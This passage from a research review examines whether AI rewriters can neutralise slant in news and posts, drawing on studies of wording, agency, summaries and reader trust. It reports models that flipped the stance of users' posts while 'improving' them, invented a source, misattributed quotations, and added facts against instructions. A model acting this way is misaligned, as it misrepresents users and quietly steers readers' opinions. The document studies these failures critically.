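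Some evidence suggests that language models make people's writing more noncommittal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined essays that participants wrote on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher among participants who relied heavily on a model than among those without access to one. The heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with, and the finding is about new essays rather than rewrites. Still, a rewriting model with the same tendency would turn definite statements into tentative ones.

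### Losing the person responsible

A rewrite can hide who did something even if it keeps the action. Consider four ways to report the same event:

- **Active:** "An officer shot and killed a man."
- **Passive:** "A man was shot and killed by an officer."
- **Passive without an agent:** "A man was shot and killed."
- **Intransitive:** "A man died in an officer-involved shooting."

The first two contain the same facts. The third omits the officer. The fourth mentions an officer but not that the officer fired, and it replaces "killed" with "died".

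Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, found that US television news used wording that obscures responsibility more often for killings by police than for killings by civilians. They then tested how such wording affects readers. According to the study's entry in a registry of experiments, *Media coverage of police*, each participant was to receive one of eight reports at random, combining the four kinds of wording with the presence or absence of a weapon. Participants who read the obscuring versions were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to want a penalty, particularly when the victim was unarmed. Because the reports were assigned at random, the wording probably caused the difference.

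Earlier experiments mostly had similar results. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) cites a 2010 study by Fausey and Boroditsky, in which wording that named an agent increased both blame and the sum people thought the agent should pay. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes two studies of reports on violence against women. In one, by Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), active wording made men assign more responsibility to the perpetrator but had no such effect on women. In the other, by Niemi and Young (2016), readers were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when the victim was the grammatical subject of about three-quarters of the sentences in a report of rape. The victim is usually the subject of a passive sentence, so passive wording might have this effect even when it names the perpetrator.

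A rewriter that changes active sentences to passive can add slant while appearing to remove it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists the passive voice as a form of political slant and describes it as favouring whoever it hides. It also lists nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, as when "the army destroyed it" becomes "the destruction occurred".

Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) used rewriting for the opposite purpose in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, where their models changed how responsible the perpetrator seemed in descriptions of violence against women. This could help writers notice the effect of their wording, but it also shows that a rewriter's developers have to decide how prominent the actor should be. Keeping the actor wherever the source names one is a reasonable minimum.

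Counting passives would not be enough to check whether a rewrite has distorted responsibility. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories* (2026) examined stories in which models retold real events. The stories contained fewer passives than the original articles, and fewer passives without an agent, but when they distorted responsibility, they tended to reduce that of the perpetrator. One story used only active clauses, but the subject of the clause about an assault was a conversation instead of a person, much as in "The conversation turned violent." Checking individual claims against the article did not reveal the problem either.

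The gap depended more on how much freedom the task gave the model than on how serious the event was. A model that rewrites sentences has much less freedom than one that writes stories, so this kind of distortion is probably rarer in its output.

### When people dispute the description

One could object that a rewriter shouldn't keep words such as "massacre" or "exploitation" just because they convey facts. If people dispute the description, using it in the writer's own voice takes a side, and Wikipedia's policy requires the writer to attribute it.

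This is a good argument for attribution, but not for vagueness. "Soldiers killed several people in what survivors called a massacre" states the killings as fact and attributes the word "massacre" to survivors. "Soldiers were involved in an incident" also avoids taking a side, but only by omitting the deaths.

Attribution requires a name, though, and the sentence may not contain one. A model can then invent a source or, like MODULAR with the headline about John McCain, write "described as". That phrase is itself a passive without an agent, so readers don't learn who made the criticism. In such cases, a rewriter would do better to flag the word and leave the attribution to an editor who can look up the source.

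### Adding known slant and asking models to remove it

In most tests of rewriters, researchers start with a slanted text and judge whether the result seems more neutral, without knowing exactly what a neutral version would have looked like. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) avoided this problem by adding slant to news articles and recording every change.

The test used 60 English articles of 180 to 260 words, each with a list of 6 to 10 basic facts. The language model GLM-5.2 rewrote each article to favour or disfavour a particular actor without adding or removing facts. It changed only one feature at a time:

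| Feature | What changed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Evaluative words, with the order of sentences fixed | 2, 4 or 6 edits |
| Agency | Grammatical subject, active or passive voice, and prominence of attribution | 1, 2 or 3 edits |
| Order | Placement of information | From a local change to a new opening and structure |

Each article had nine versions, one for each of three features at each of three strengths, for a total of 540. Validation checks confirmed that every version kept the facts and changed only the intended feature.

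Liu then tested three models from different families. Each model was first given a single article and asked whether its presentation was slanted, how, and in which direction, with a warning that there might be nothing wrong. The model was then given the article again with its own diagnosis and asked to write a version with as little framing as possible, while keeping the facts, quotations, attributions and causal relations. It never saw the original article or the list of edits.

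The main measure is the intervention reversal rate. If $E$ is the set of edits that added the slant and $E_{\text{rev}}$ is the set that the model's rewrite $\hat{x}$ reversed, then

$$\text{IRR}(\hat{x};E) = \frac{|E_{\text{rev}}(\hat{x})|}{|E|}.$$

If an article contains six added loaded words and the model undoes three of them, the rate is 0.5. A separate score measures how well the rewrite preserves the facts.

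| Result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-Plus | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact preservation | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.837 |
| Reversal rate, all edits | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Reversal rate, wording | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.041 |
| Reversal rate, agency | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.091 |
| Reversal rate, order | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Reversal rate after a correct diagnosis | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.065 |
| Articles with a correct diagnosis | 12.8% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
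| Original articles wrongly flagged | 16.7% | 25.0% | 75.4% |

By this measure, the models left more than 90 per cent of the edits in place. Even when a model had correctly identified both the feature and the direction, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1 per cent), compared with 4.9 per cent in the remaining cases. In one example, DeepSeek identified the order of information as favouring the target but kept that order in its rewrite.

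Loaded words were the easiest feature to recognise, but DeepSeek and Kimi reversed changes in agency more often. The models reversed strong interventions more often than weak ones, but the reversal rate stayed below 0.09 even at the highest strength. On the 180 strongest versions, letting the models reason before answering raised the rate by 0.025 for DeepSeek, lowered it by 0.021 for Qwen and made no difference for Kimi.

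### How much the reversal rate can tell us

A model can remove the slant an edit added without restoring the original wording. If the original article says that a senator "criticised" a bill and the slanted version says "savaged", for example, the model could write "objected to". Liu did not require the exact original wording, but the paper doesn't explain how close a rewrite had to be to count as a reversal. If the rule was strict, Liu may have counted many successful rewrites as failures.

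This problem particularly affects the order of information. Many orders can be fair, and a model that has never been given the original cannot determine which one its author chose. The rate for order may therefore be low partly because the task is impossible.

The measure also treats the original articles as neutral, although they came from ordinary news and may have been slanted themselves. It therefore does not reward a rewriter for improving on the original. Kimi flagged three-quarters of the original articles, and some of those flags may have been justified, though probably not most.

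The fact score uses a fixed rule to match words and numbers in the rewrite to the list of facts, so it can count a good paraphrase as a loss and may miss an error that uses the right words, such as swapping who accused whom. A score of 0.84 could mean that rewriting removed about a sixth of the facts, or that the rule fails to match some facts even when the text contains them all. Scoring the original articles by the same rule would have helped to show which.

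An unchanged copy of the slanted article would have a reversal rate of zero and probably a high fact score. The models' results are not far from this, so the models may have edited very little. If so, they failed to neutralise the article, and their results do not show that facts are easy to preserve in a thorough rewrite.

A strict rule has less effect on the finding that a correct diagnosis hardly helps, because the same rule applied to articles with and without a correct diagnosis. But articles with a correct diagnosis contained 3.5 added edits on average, compared with 2.2 in the others, so they probably included more strong interventions. Since the models reversed strong interventions more often anyway, the benefit of a correct diagnosis may be even smaller than the figures suggest.

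The test has no human comparison, and an experienced editor might also score low without access to the original. The exact rates are therefore a poor estimate of how much slant a rewriter leaves behind. The test better supports the conclusion that a model that can name a slant may still fail to remove it, which matters for pipelines that pass a detector's diagnosis to a rewriter.

A sentence rewriter can't reorder paragraphs, but order also matters within a sentence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives the example of a policy that "improved some metrics, but critics remain focused on the costs". The word "but" gives more weight to what follows it, so swapping the two halves would favour the policy without changing any facts.

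### Rewritten posts that changed sides

The clearest evidence that models add slant comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of social media posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute asked nine models from five families to improve posts on six contested topics. The models also drafted new posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics.

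The models were instructed to keep the user's "voice and meaning". Each request was to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model produced five rewrites per request.

The researchers measured a text's position by combining five classifiers into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A text changes sides if its score crosses 0.5. They selected only original posts that the classifiers had placed on the correct side. The table shows how often the improved posts changed sides.

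| Topic | Against → in favour, nine models | In favour → against, nine models | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15–57% | 0.6–6% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 6–18% | 0.9–5% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2–16% | 0.5–4% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
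| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The rewrites often reversed a post's stance, and on several topics they did so far more often in one direction than the other. Gemma 3 12B reversed the stance in 61 per cent of its rewrites of posts against feminism, but in only 0.4 per cent of its rewrites of supportive posts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested, reversed the stance less often than most of the others, but still did so in almost a fifth of its rewrites of posts against feminism.

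The drafting task also produced one-sided changes. Between 15 and 37 per cent of posts based on arguments against gun control supported it, and 11 to 23 per cent of those based on arguments for the death penalty opposed it.

Some rewrites clearly reversed the user's opinion. One replaced the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" with "#ProChoice". Another post mocked alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax. Its rewrite took the alarm seriously, invented a source by adding that "new research shows" the ice thinning, and ended with "#ClimateAction".

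The percentages are less certain than the examples, because the classifiers make mistakes. They correctly placed 82 per cent of the human-written posts on feminism and 92 per cent of those on climate change. The dataset also contains few posts that deny climate change. Random errors would push posts in both directions, so they can't explain the imbalance. But the classifiers could mistake a change of tone for a change of opinion, because polished, upbeat writing may resemble supportive posts. However, telling a model to adopt a more conservative viewpoint weakened and eventually reversed its shift in favour of abortion, which suggests that the scores respond to opinion.

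Rewrites that stayed on the same side also shifted. For Gemma 3 12B, the average shift favoured the topic in every case except atheism. A model's stated opinions predicted these shifts only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, so a political questionnaire is a poor way to predict how a model will edit. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were positive, but their rewrites tended to shift users' posts against it.

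These models were not neutralising the posts, and a request to make a post more engaging invites stronger language. A rewriter with instructions to tone down a text would probably change sides less often. It could still soften one side more than the other, as a simplified formula from the study helps to show. If $x$ is the position of the original text and $y$ that of the rewrite, then

$$y = mx + (1-m)\nu.$$

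Here $\nu$ is the position the model treats as neutral, and $m$ is the weight it gives the original. Suppose $m$ is 0.8 and $\nu$ is 0.6. A text at 0.2 moves to 0.28, and one at 0.8 moves to 0.76. Both began equally far from the midpoint of 0.5, but the first moved twice as far. Each rewrite might look like a reasonable softening, and the imbalance would appear only when someone compared many rewrites from both sides.

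The prompt can also add slant. The same team tested a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and found that its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. The team removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*). Developers could test a neutralising prompt in the same way.

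### Slant in summaries and articles

Researchers have studied slant in model-written summaries and articles more often than in rewritten sentences. Summarising involves selecting which facts to include, so it can introduce slant in more ways than rewriting a sentence can.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. The dataset calls for one-sentence summaries, which are fairly close in form to rewritten sentences. The human summary of one article reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, according to a study. One system wrote instead that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". This version added a dramatic interpretation and left out the kinds of meat and the source.

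Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it encouraged a particular interpretation of the event. The researchers compared these votes with expert labels for 320 summaries and found substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.62. Experts agreed with 77.8 per cent of the "framed" labels but also found framing in 16.3 per cent of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". To correct for this, the researchers estimated the framing rate of a set of summaries $S$ as

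$$FR(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} w_s,$$

where $w_s$ is 0.778 for a summary with the first label and 0.163 for one with the second. If the models label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the estimate is 53 per cent.

Human summaries of political news had about the same rate, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. On health and science, the human rate was 31 per cent, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. The correction assumes that the judges make the same errors for every system, which may not hold if fluent writing influences them. The measure also doesn't distinguish framing that a model added from framing it carried over from the article, though the human summaries provide a partial comparison.

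Fine-tuning on the dataset's own human summaries was associated with framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower, which may be the most useful result for rewriting. It suggests that restrained examples can reduce added slant. However, some systems with low rates wrote poor summaries, so a low rate alone doesn't mean a system is good.

The direction of the slant is less clear. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) asked four models that are now old for pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and ordinary summaries. The ordinary summaries were harder for a classifier to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones than from the pro-Republican ones, and the difference was largest on gun control. This doesn't show that the ordinary summaries departed from their sources, because the sources may have leaned the same way.

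In *Left, Right, or Center*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) instead report that summaries drift towards the centre. They had nine models summarise 1,000 articles, split evenly between left, centre and right outlets, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label each summary left, centre or right. When they asked for a left-leaning or right-leaning summary and the label didn't match, it was usually "centre". GPT-5's summaries received the requested label 89 per cent of the time when they asked for a left-leaning summary, but 61 per cent when they asked for a right-leaning one. When they asked for a faithful summary, the label matched the outlet's in only about 38 to 44 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

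This is weak evidence that the models removed political slant. Gemini was among the models that labelled too many of the original articles centrist, so its judging may explain part of the drift. Its macro-F1 on full articles, the average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was only 0.43, so faithful summaries may be about as easy to place as the articles. A plainly written article from a left-leaning outlet may also deserve a "centre" label.

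Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their test, summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. They used a different classifier, applied it to single sentences for one of their measures, and gave the models several articles at once. The two results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it hard to predict from summaries which way a sentence rewriter will shift a text.

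They also found that the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. None of their methods clearly improved how well a summary preserved the articles' attitude to the people and organisations mentioned most, although prompts changed the general tone much more easily. A neutralising rewriter shouldn't preserve every attitude in its source, so this measure doesn't apply directly to one. But the finding suggests that asking for fairness in general gives developers little control over how a text treats a particular person.

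Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed*, studied 10,850 news articles written by seven models. Each model received ten statements from named speakers on a political topic, of which between one and nine were left-leaning and the rest right-leaning. It had to quote the speakers without distorting their meaning, but 33 to 38 per cent of the quotations attributed a right-leaning view to a left-leaning speaker or vice versa.

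Yoo and Shin interpret this as manipulation that serves the models' political preferences, but the models, or GPT-4o as the scorer, may simply have mixed up the speakers' names. If a model quoted statements in proportion to their number and attached names at random, the expected share of reversed quotations would be $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of left-leaning statements. This is 18 per cent when the split is one to nine, 42 per cent when it is three to seven and 50 per cent when it is even. The average across the study's five proportions is 34 per cent, almost exactly what Yoo and Shin found. Random mix-ups wouldn't explain why 67 per cent of the reversals by DeepSeek's distilled model went from right to left, although GPT-4o's own reversals were nearly even at 52 per cent.

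A sentence rewriter usually deals with one or two speakers, so it has fewer chances to confuse them than a merging rewriter does. When either confuses them, the result is equally wrong for the people quoted.

The same study found that, on average, only 11 per cent of articles were neutral when the statements were evenly balanced. This is weak evidence about neutralising, because under the prompt the models were "not obligated to maintain neutrality". The reversed quotations are a more relevant failure, because the prompt made no such exception to its rule against distorting quotations.

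### When a middle wording is wrong

A rewriter can create false balance in a single sentence by choosing wording halfway between two claims when the evidence supports only one. Yoo and Shin cite Entman's later work on reports that seem neutral but use a "both-sides" frame to serve particular interests. They therefore classify neutral articles as a third political position.

A rewriter that merges sentences might combine "Emissions from fossil fuels are warming the planet" and "The climate scare is a hoax" into "The causes of climate change are disputed." Some people do dispute them, but readers will probably conclude that the evidence is divided. A better version would state the first claim as fact and, if the second matters to the story, say who made it.

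Evidence alone can't settle a question of values, such as whether a state should have the death penalty, but a fair sentence can attribute each view to the people who hold it. Many political statements mix values with facts, and a rewriter has to treat the two differently. In "The cruel death penalty does not deter murder", the word "cruel" is a moral judgement that a writer could attribute, while the claim about deterrence needs checking against research.

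Training a rewriter to produce text without a detectable political stance could make false balance more common. In their test of Grok, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave a judge model example sentences labelled as for, against or neutral on abortion. An example labelled "for" reported a systematic review which found that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month, while one labelled "neutral" stated that there is "significant debate" about when a fetus can feel pain.

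These labels make sense for detecting stance, because people use the review to argue for abortion rights. If used to train a rewriter, they would reward it for replacing a specific finding with a statement that people disagree. Even if the finding is open to challenge, readers of the new sentence would not learn what the review found. A finding that supports the other side could disappear in the same way, so the rewriter might treat both sides equally and still make the text less informative.

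Models also make the opposite error. One turned the post calling climate change a hoax into a call for climate action, which was closer to the scientific evidence but misrepresented the user. A neutral report should say that the user called climate change a hoax, without endorsing or correcting the claim.

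## How readers respond to neutralised news

Readers can still find a rewrite slanted even when a classifier, an LLM judge and an editor all rate it as neutral. Partisans tend to see neutral or balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues described it in 1985, and other researchers have since found it across many topics, media and countries.

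Readers may object even to a neutral sentence, such as "The mayor's aides said on Tuesday that the cuts had led three clinics to close." A supporter of the mayor might object that it leaves out the money saved, and an opponent that it doesn't call the cuts reckless, so no wording is likely to satisfy both.

A rewriter can reduce the impression of bias if particular words and constructions cause it, but rewording will not help if readers project bias onto any text they associate with the other side. *Can AI Debias the News?* tested these possibilities in two experiments, one that used milder synonyms and one that made deeper changes.

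### Milder synonyms

In the synonym experiment, 176 US Republicans each read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, along with the short description under each headline. The researchers had chosen the ten headlines that another group of conservatives trusted least out of twenty. OpenAI's o3-mini then replaced emotionally charged words with milder ones that expressed the same viewpoint. For each headline, participants saw either the original or the rewritten version at random.

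Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the headline was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider its perspective. At the end they saw the headlines again and rated their bias against conservatives from 0 to 6. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta D_{ij} + \gamma F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is reader $i$'s rating of headline $j$, $\alpha_i$ is how generously that reader rates in general, and $F_{ij}$ is how familiar the reader was with the topic. $D_{ij}$ is 1 for the rewritten version and 0 for the original, so $\beta$ is the effect of rewriting in points on the rating scale.

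Neutralising the text had an estimated effect of −0.09 on perceived bias (p = .167) and 0.05 on trust (p = .415), and the other two ratings showed no clear change either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for trust runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so a gain in trust of more than about a sixth of a point is unlikely.

Another 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side and rated the rewritten ones as less biased, giving them an average of 59.4 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for the originals. This would be a reduction of 0.22 points on the main experiment's scale, about the largest that experiment's margin of error allows.

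Comparison seems to make framing easier to see. In *Human-Centered AI for Exploring Global Framing Patterns in Climate Disaster News*, Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer (2026) asked ten people to identify how articles framed a disaster. They were right 60 per cent of the time when they read a single article and every time when they compared two, though practice may have helped. Since people rarely read two versions of a headline, side-by-side tests probably overstate what a rewriter achieves in ordinary use.

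### One headline in three versions

The most detailed example in *Can AI Debias the News?* is a headline about an executive order on hiring. The reframed version comes from the second experiment.

| Version | Headline | Effect of the order, according to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate | Businesses can discriminate more easily when hiring |
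| Milder synonyms | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate | The same |
| Reframed | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination | Simpler hiring regulations, which "could permit" discrimination |

The synonyms leave the accusation intact. A conservative who rejects the claim that the order licenses discrimination is unlikely to accept that it permits discrimination. The prompt also told the model to choose words that were still emotive, so the experiment tested very light editing.

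The softened headline still altered the facts, because "criticism" suggests that Trump only said something about the Act, when he had issued an executive order. When 87 conservatives compared the original and softened headlines, they said in 24 per cent of their judgements that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed.

In the reframing experiment, the researchers let o3-mini restructure whole sentences. They used the same ten headlines, and the final sample had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. They now asked each group about bias against its own side. The table shows how much rewriting changed the ratings in both experiments.

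| Rating | Synonyms, conservatives | Reframing, conservatives | Reframing, liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against own side | −0.09 | −0.38 | 0.05 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Would consider the perspective | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

(The reframing figures come from an analysis that also included simulated readers. Without them, the effects on conservatives were slightly smaller, at −0.34 for bias and 0.37 for trust.)

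All four effects on conservatives are larger than chance would explain, but they are modest. The conservatives who helped select the headlines had given them average trust ratings between 3.4 and 4.0. A headline at 3.7 would rise to about 4.1, just past the midpoint of the scale.

Liberals rated the reframed headlines no lower than the originals on any question and trusted them slightly more. The researchers had worried that liberals would find them watered down.

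Reframing had the largest effect on people who distrusted the media, raising their trust in a headline by 0.36 points, compared with 0.17 for people with high trust. How strongly participants identified with their political side made no detectable difference, although the hostile media effect might suggest that reframing would have the least effect on committed partisans.

The study used only ten headlines, all from one outlet in one week, so its margins of error account for variation between readers better than variation between headlines. The researchers chose these headlines because conservatives distrusted them, and milder headlines would leave less room for improvement. Nobody has yet tested the reverse, with liberals reading reframed headlines from a conservative outlet such as Fox News.

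### Neutral or tailored?

The reframing prompt included instructions for o3-mini to lower the emotional intensity and to match "a conservative communication style". The second instruction makes it doubtful that the experiment tested neutralising, because a neutral text should be the same whoever reads it. This approach would rewrite liberal headlines in a conservative style for conservative readers, and presumably conservative headlines in a liberal style for liberal readers.

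The researchers have a reasonable case for their approach. Both prompts told the model not to add or remove facts, to keep legitimate criticism and to make clear whether an outcome was good or bad. Liberals saw no more bias against their side in the reframed versions, as they might have if the headlines had swapped a liberal slant for a conservative one. The researchers also argue that democracy needs people to consider views they don't already hold, so getting a conservative to stop dismissing a liberal column unread is valuable in itself. They state that removing signs of an author's opposing views is different from making an account more accurate or less slanted.

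But the Civil Rights Act rewrite does more than remove such signs. It adds that the White House aimed to simplify regulations, which the original description does not mention. This gives the order a more favourable purpose and breaks the prompt's rule against adding facts. The rewrite also uses "viewed as" without naming the accuser, who was the MSNBC columnist.

A more neutral headline might be "Trump's order on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate, MSNBC columnist argues". It attributes the claim to the columnist without weakening it. We don't know how conservatives would react to it. The two prompts differed both in how much the model could restructure the text and in whose style it should adopt, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of reframing from that of tailoring.

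Changes in meaning may also explain part of the result. When 88 conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they said a factual claim had changed in 38 per cent of their judgements. The researchers argue that such changes did not drive the effects, because $\beta$ stayed the same when they controlled for each headline pair's average rating for similarity of meaning.

This check is weak because adding $M_j$ would leave $\beta$ almost unchanged even if altered facts caused the whole effect. $M_j$ is the same whether a participant saw the original or the rewrite, and the version each participant saw was chosen at random. A better check would add the product $D_{ij}M_j$ to test whether rewriting had a larger effect on the headlines whose meaning changed most. With ten headlines, though, it could detect only a strong pattern.

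The researchers did not select headlines for accuracy, and they warn that the method could also make readers more receptive to false claims. They recommend applying it only to verified content. Readers also cannot check the new framing from the headline alone. Someone who clicks on a calm headline and finds the original angry column may trust the outlet less, but the experiments did not test this.

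### Loaded phrases, trust and opinions

Other research shows that a few words can matter a great deal, although the synonym experiment might suggest that single words don't. Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, ran two experiments with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. They described the same policy in words that favour the liberal view ("expand voting rights"), words that favour the conservative view ("reduce election security") or neutral words ("expand mail-in voting").

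*More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants read such statements from fictional speakers, together with a detailed factual account of the event. The researchers told participants to treat this account as completely accurate. Participants still trusted speakers who used the other side's language far less than neutral speakers, and trusted speakers who used their own side's language more than neutral ones.

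The result probably differs from that of the synonym experiment because of the judgements the phrases express. "Expand voting rights" and "reduce election security" express opposite judgements of a policy, while "license" and "permission" express the same one. If so, a rewriter needs to find the phrase that expresses the judgement, and making the surrounding text less emotional will achieve little.

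These results also suggest that an outlet that neutralises its language may gain trust from opponents but lose some from its own audience, who prefer to hear their side's terms. Neutral language did best across both parties combined. The liberals in the reframing experiment showed no such loss of trust, perhaps because the reframed headlines still reported criticism of Trump. Another possible reason is that the fictional speakers had no known affiliation, so their wording was the main clue to whose side they were on.

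Wording affects opinion as well as trust. In their other experiment, Walker and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the actions described. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more when each group read descriptions in its own side's language. According to Dolan, more detail about the event weakened this effect but did not remove it. A loaded phrase may therefore shape opinion more in a headline than in a long article.

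Research with machine-written articles suggests the same. *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024) describes a pilot study about an increase in US interest rates in March 2023. The researchers collected facts from real coverage and had GPT write articles that varied in their selection of facts and their framing. For a positive selection, they gave GPT 16 positive facts. For positive framing, they gave it four positive quotes and opinions and told it to use a positive tone. Other versions were negative or neutral.

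Reading a single slightly biased article measurably changed people's views of the topic, and negative slant had the stronger effect. Part of this effect may come from the added quotes and opinions, which change the article's content as well as its tone. Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer cite a related 2025 paper by Tohidi, Haider and Watts, *Rethinking news framing with large language models*, for the finding that tone can significantly change how readers interpret an article even when its facts stay the same.

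If slanted wording can change readers' opinions, neutral wording may protect them from an influence they never notice. A rewriter could then be useful even when ratings of bias don't change, as in the synonym experiment. To test this, researchers would have to ask readers what they believe about the event after reading each version. *Can AI Debias the News?* measured only reactions to the headlines.

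### Simulated readers

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new prompt is slow and expensive, so developers may instead ask a language model how readers would respond. *WildFrame* (Lior, 2025) provides some evidence that this could work. When statements were reframed to sound more positive or negative, the responses of eight models correlated with people's at 0.57 or higher, and both people and models responded more to positive reframing. The correlation shows that the responses follow a similar pattern, but the effects could still differ in size.

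*Can AI Debias the News?* compared the effect sizes directly by simulating a counterpart for nearly every participant. Each prompt included the participant's age, gender, race, political side, questionnaire scores and familiarity with each topic. The model then rated the same versions of the ten headlines as that participant had. The table shows the effects of rewriting on simulated readers based on o3-mini, which had also written the new headlines.

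| Rating | Synonyms, simulated conservatives | Reframing, simulated conservatives | Reframing, simulated liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against own side | −0.44 | −0.96 | −0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Tells the whole story | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Would consider the perspective | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.03 |

For the milder synonyms, the simulation predicted clear improvements on all four ratings, but people had shown none. For the reframed headlines, it predicted the right direction of change for conservatives, but two and a half times the actual reduction in perceived bias. Its prediction for trust was much closer, at 0.50 compared with an actual 0.41.

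The researchers repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, and all five predicted clear effects for the synonyms. Newer models were not more accurate. GPT-5, the most recent of the six, overestimated the effects of reframing more than any other model on three of the four ratings. Three of the models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines.

The models also mispredicted which readers would respond most to reframing, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have aimed the tool at the wrong readers. In all six models, reframing increased trust and openness more for simulated readers who identified strongly with their political side, but this pattern did not appear among people. Simulated conservatives responded more if they trusted the media, whereas among people the effect was larger for those who distrusted it.

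One reason may be that the models are more sensitive to wording than people are. In the synonym experiment, familiarity with a topic affected people's ratings far more than the version they saw. Readers one standard deviation more familiar with a topic rated the headline 0.87 points more trustworthy. For the simulated readers, the difference was 0.03 points, although the prompt included each person's familiarity. The models also received all ten headlines at once, which may have made differences in tone easier to detect, as in a side-by-side comparison.

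This is a serious problem for testing rewriters. A team that relied on simulated readers would have wrongly concluded that the synonyms worked. Adding more simulated readers would only have made the team more confident in that conclusion, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not an error that every simulated reader shares.

The simulation correctly ranked reframing above synonyms, so it may help in choosing which versions to test on people. However, this is only one ranking, and a random guess would have had an even chance of being right. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), whom the researchers cite, replicated 156 psychology experiments with language models, which reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects but generally exaggerated their size. Models from other companies, and OpenAI's models since GPT-5, may do better, but a developer would need data from real readers to know.

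### A full article in a neutral tone

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested rewrites of a full news article about emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. ChatGPT and Grok rewrote the article in either a neutral or an emotional tone, with either several perspectives or only one. Forty-five US readers read each rewrite, and another 45 read the original.

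| Version | Bias (1–7) | One-sided arguments (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Disgust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.38 | 2.62 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 | 5.20 | 2.80 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 | 5.44 | 3.36 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 | 5.42 | 3.36 |

The neutral, balanced version is the closest to what a neutralising rewriter should produce. Readers found it slightly less biased than the original and trusted it slightly less, but both differences are small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that neutral rewriting made this article more credible. The clearest finding is that rewriting the article in an emotional tone made readers feel more disgust than the original did.

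Readers also barely noticed when an article gave only one side. They rated the neutral, one-sided version 5.42 for one-sided arguments and the neutral, balanced version 5.27. This fits with how informational bias works, since readers who don't know the opposing arguments can't notice that they are missing. If the finding holds more widely, reader ratings are a poor test of whether a neutrally worded rewrite has dropped a viewpoint.

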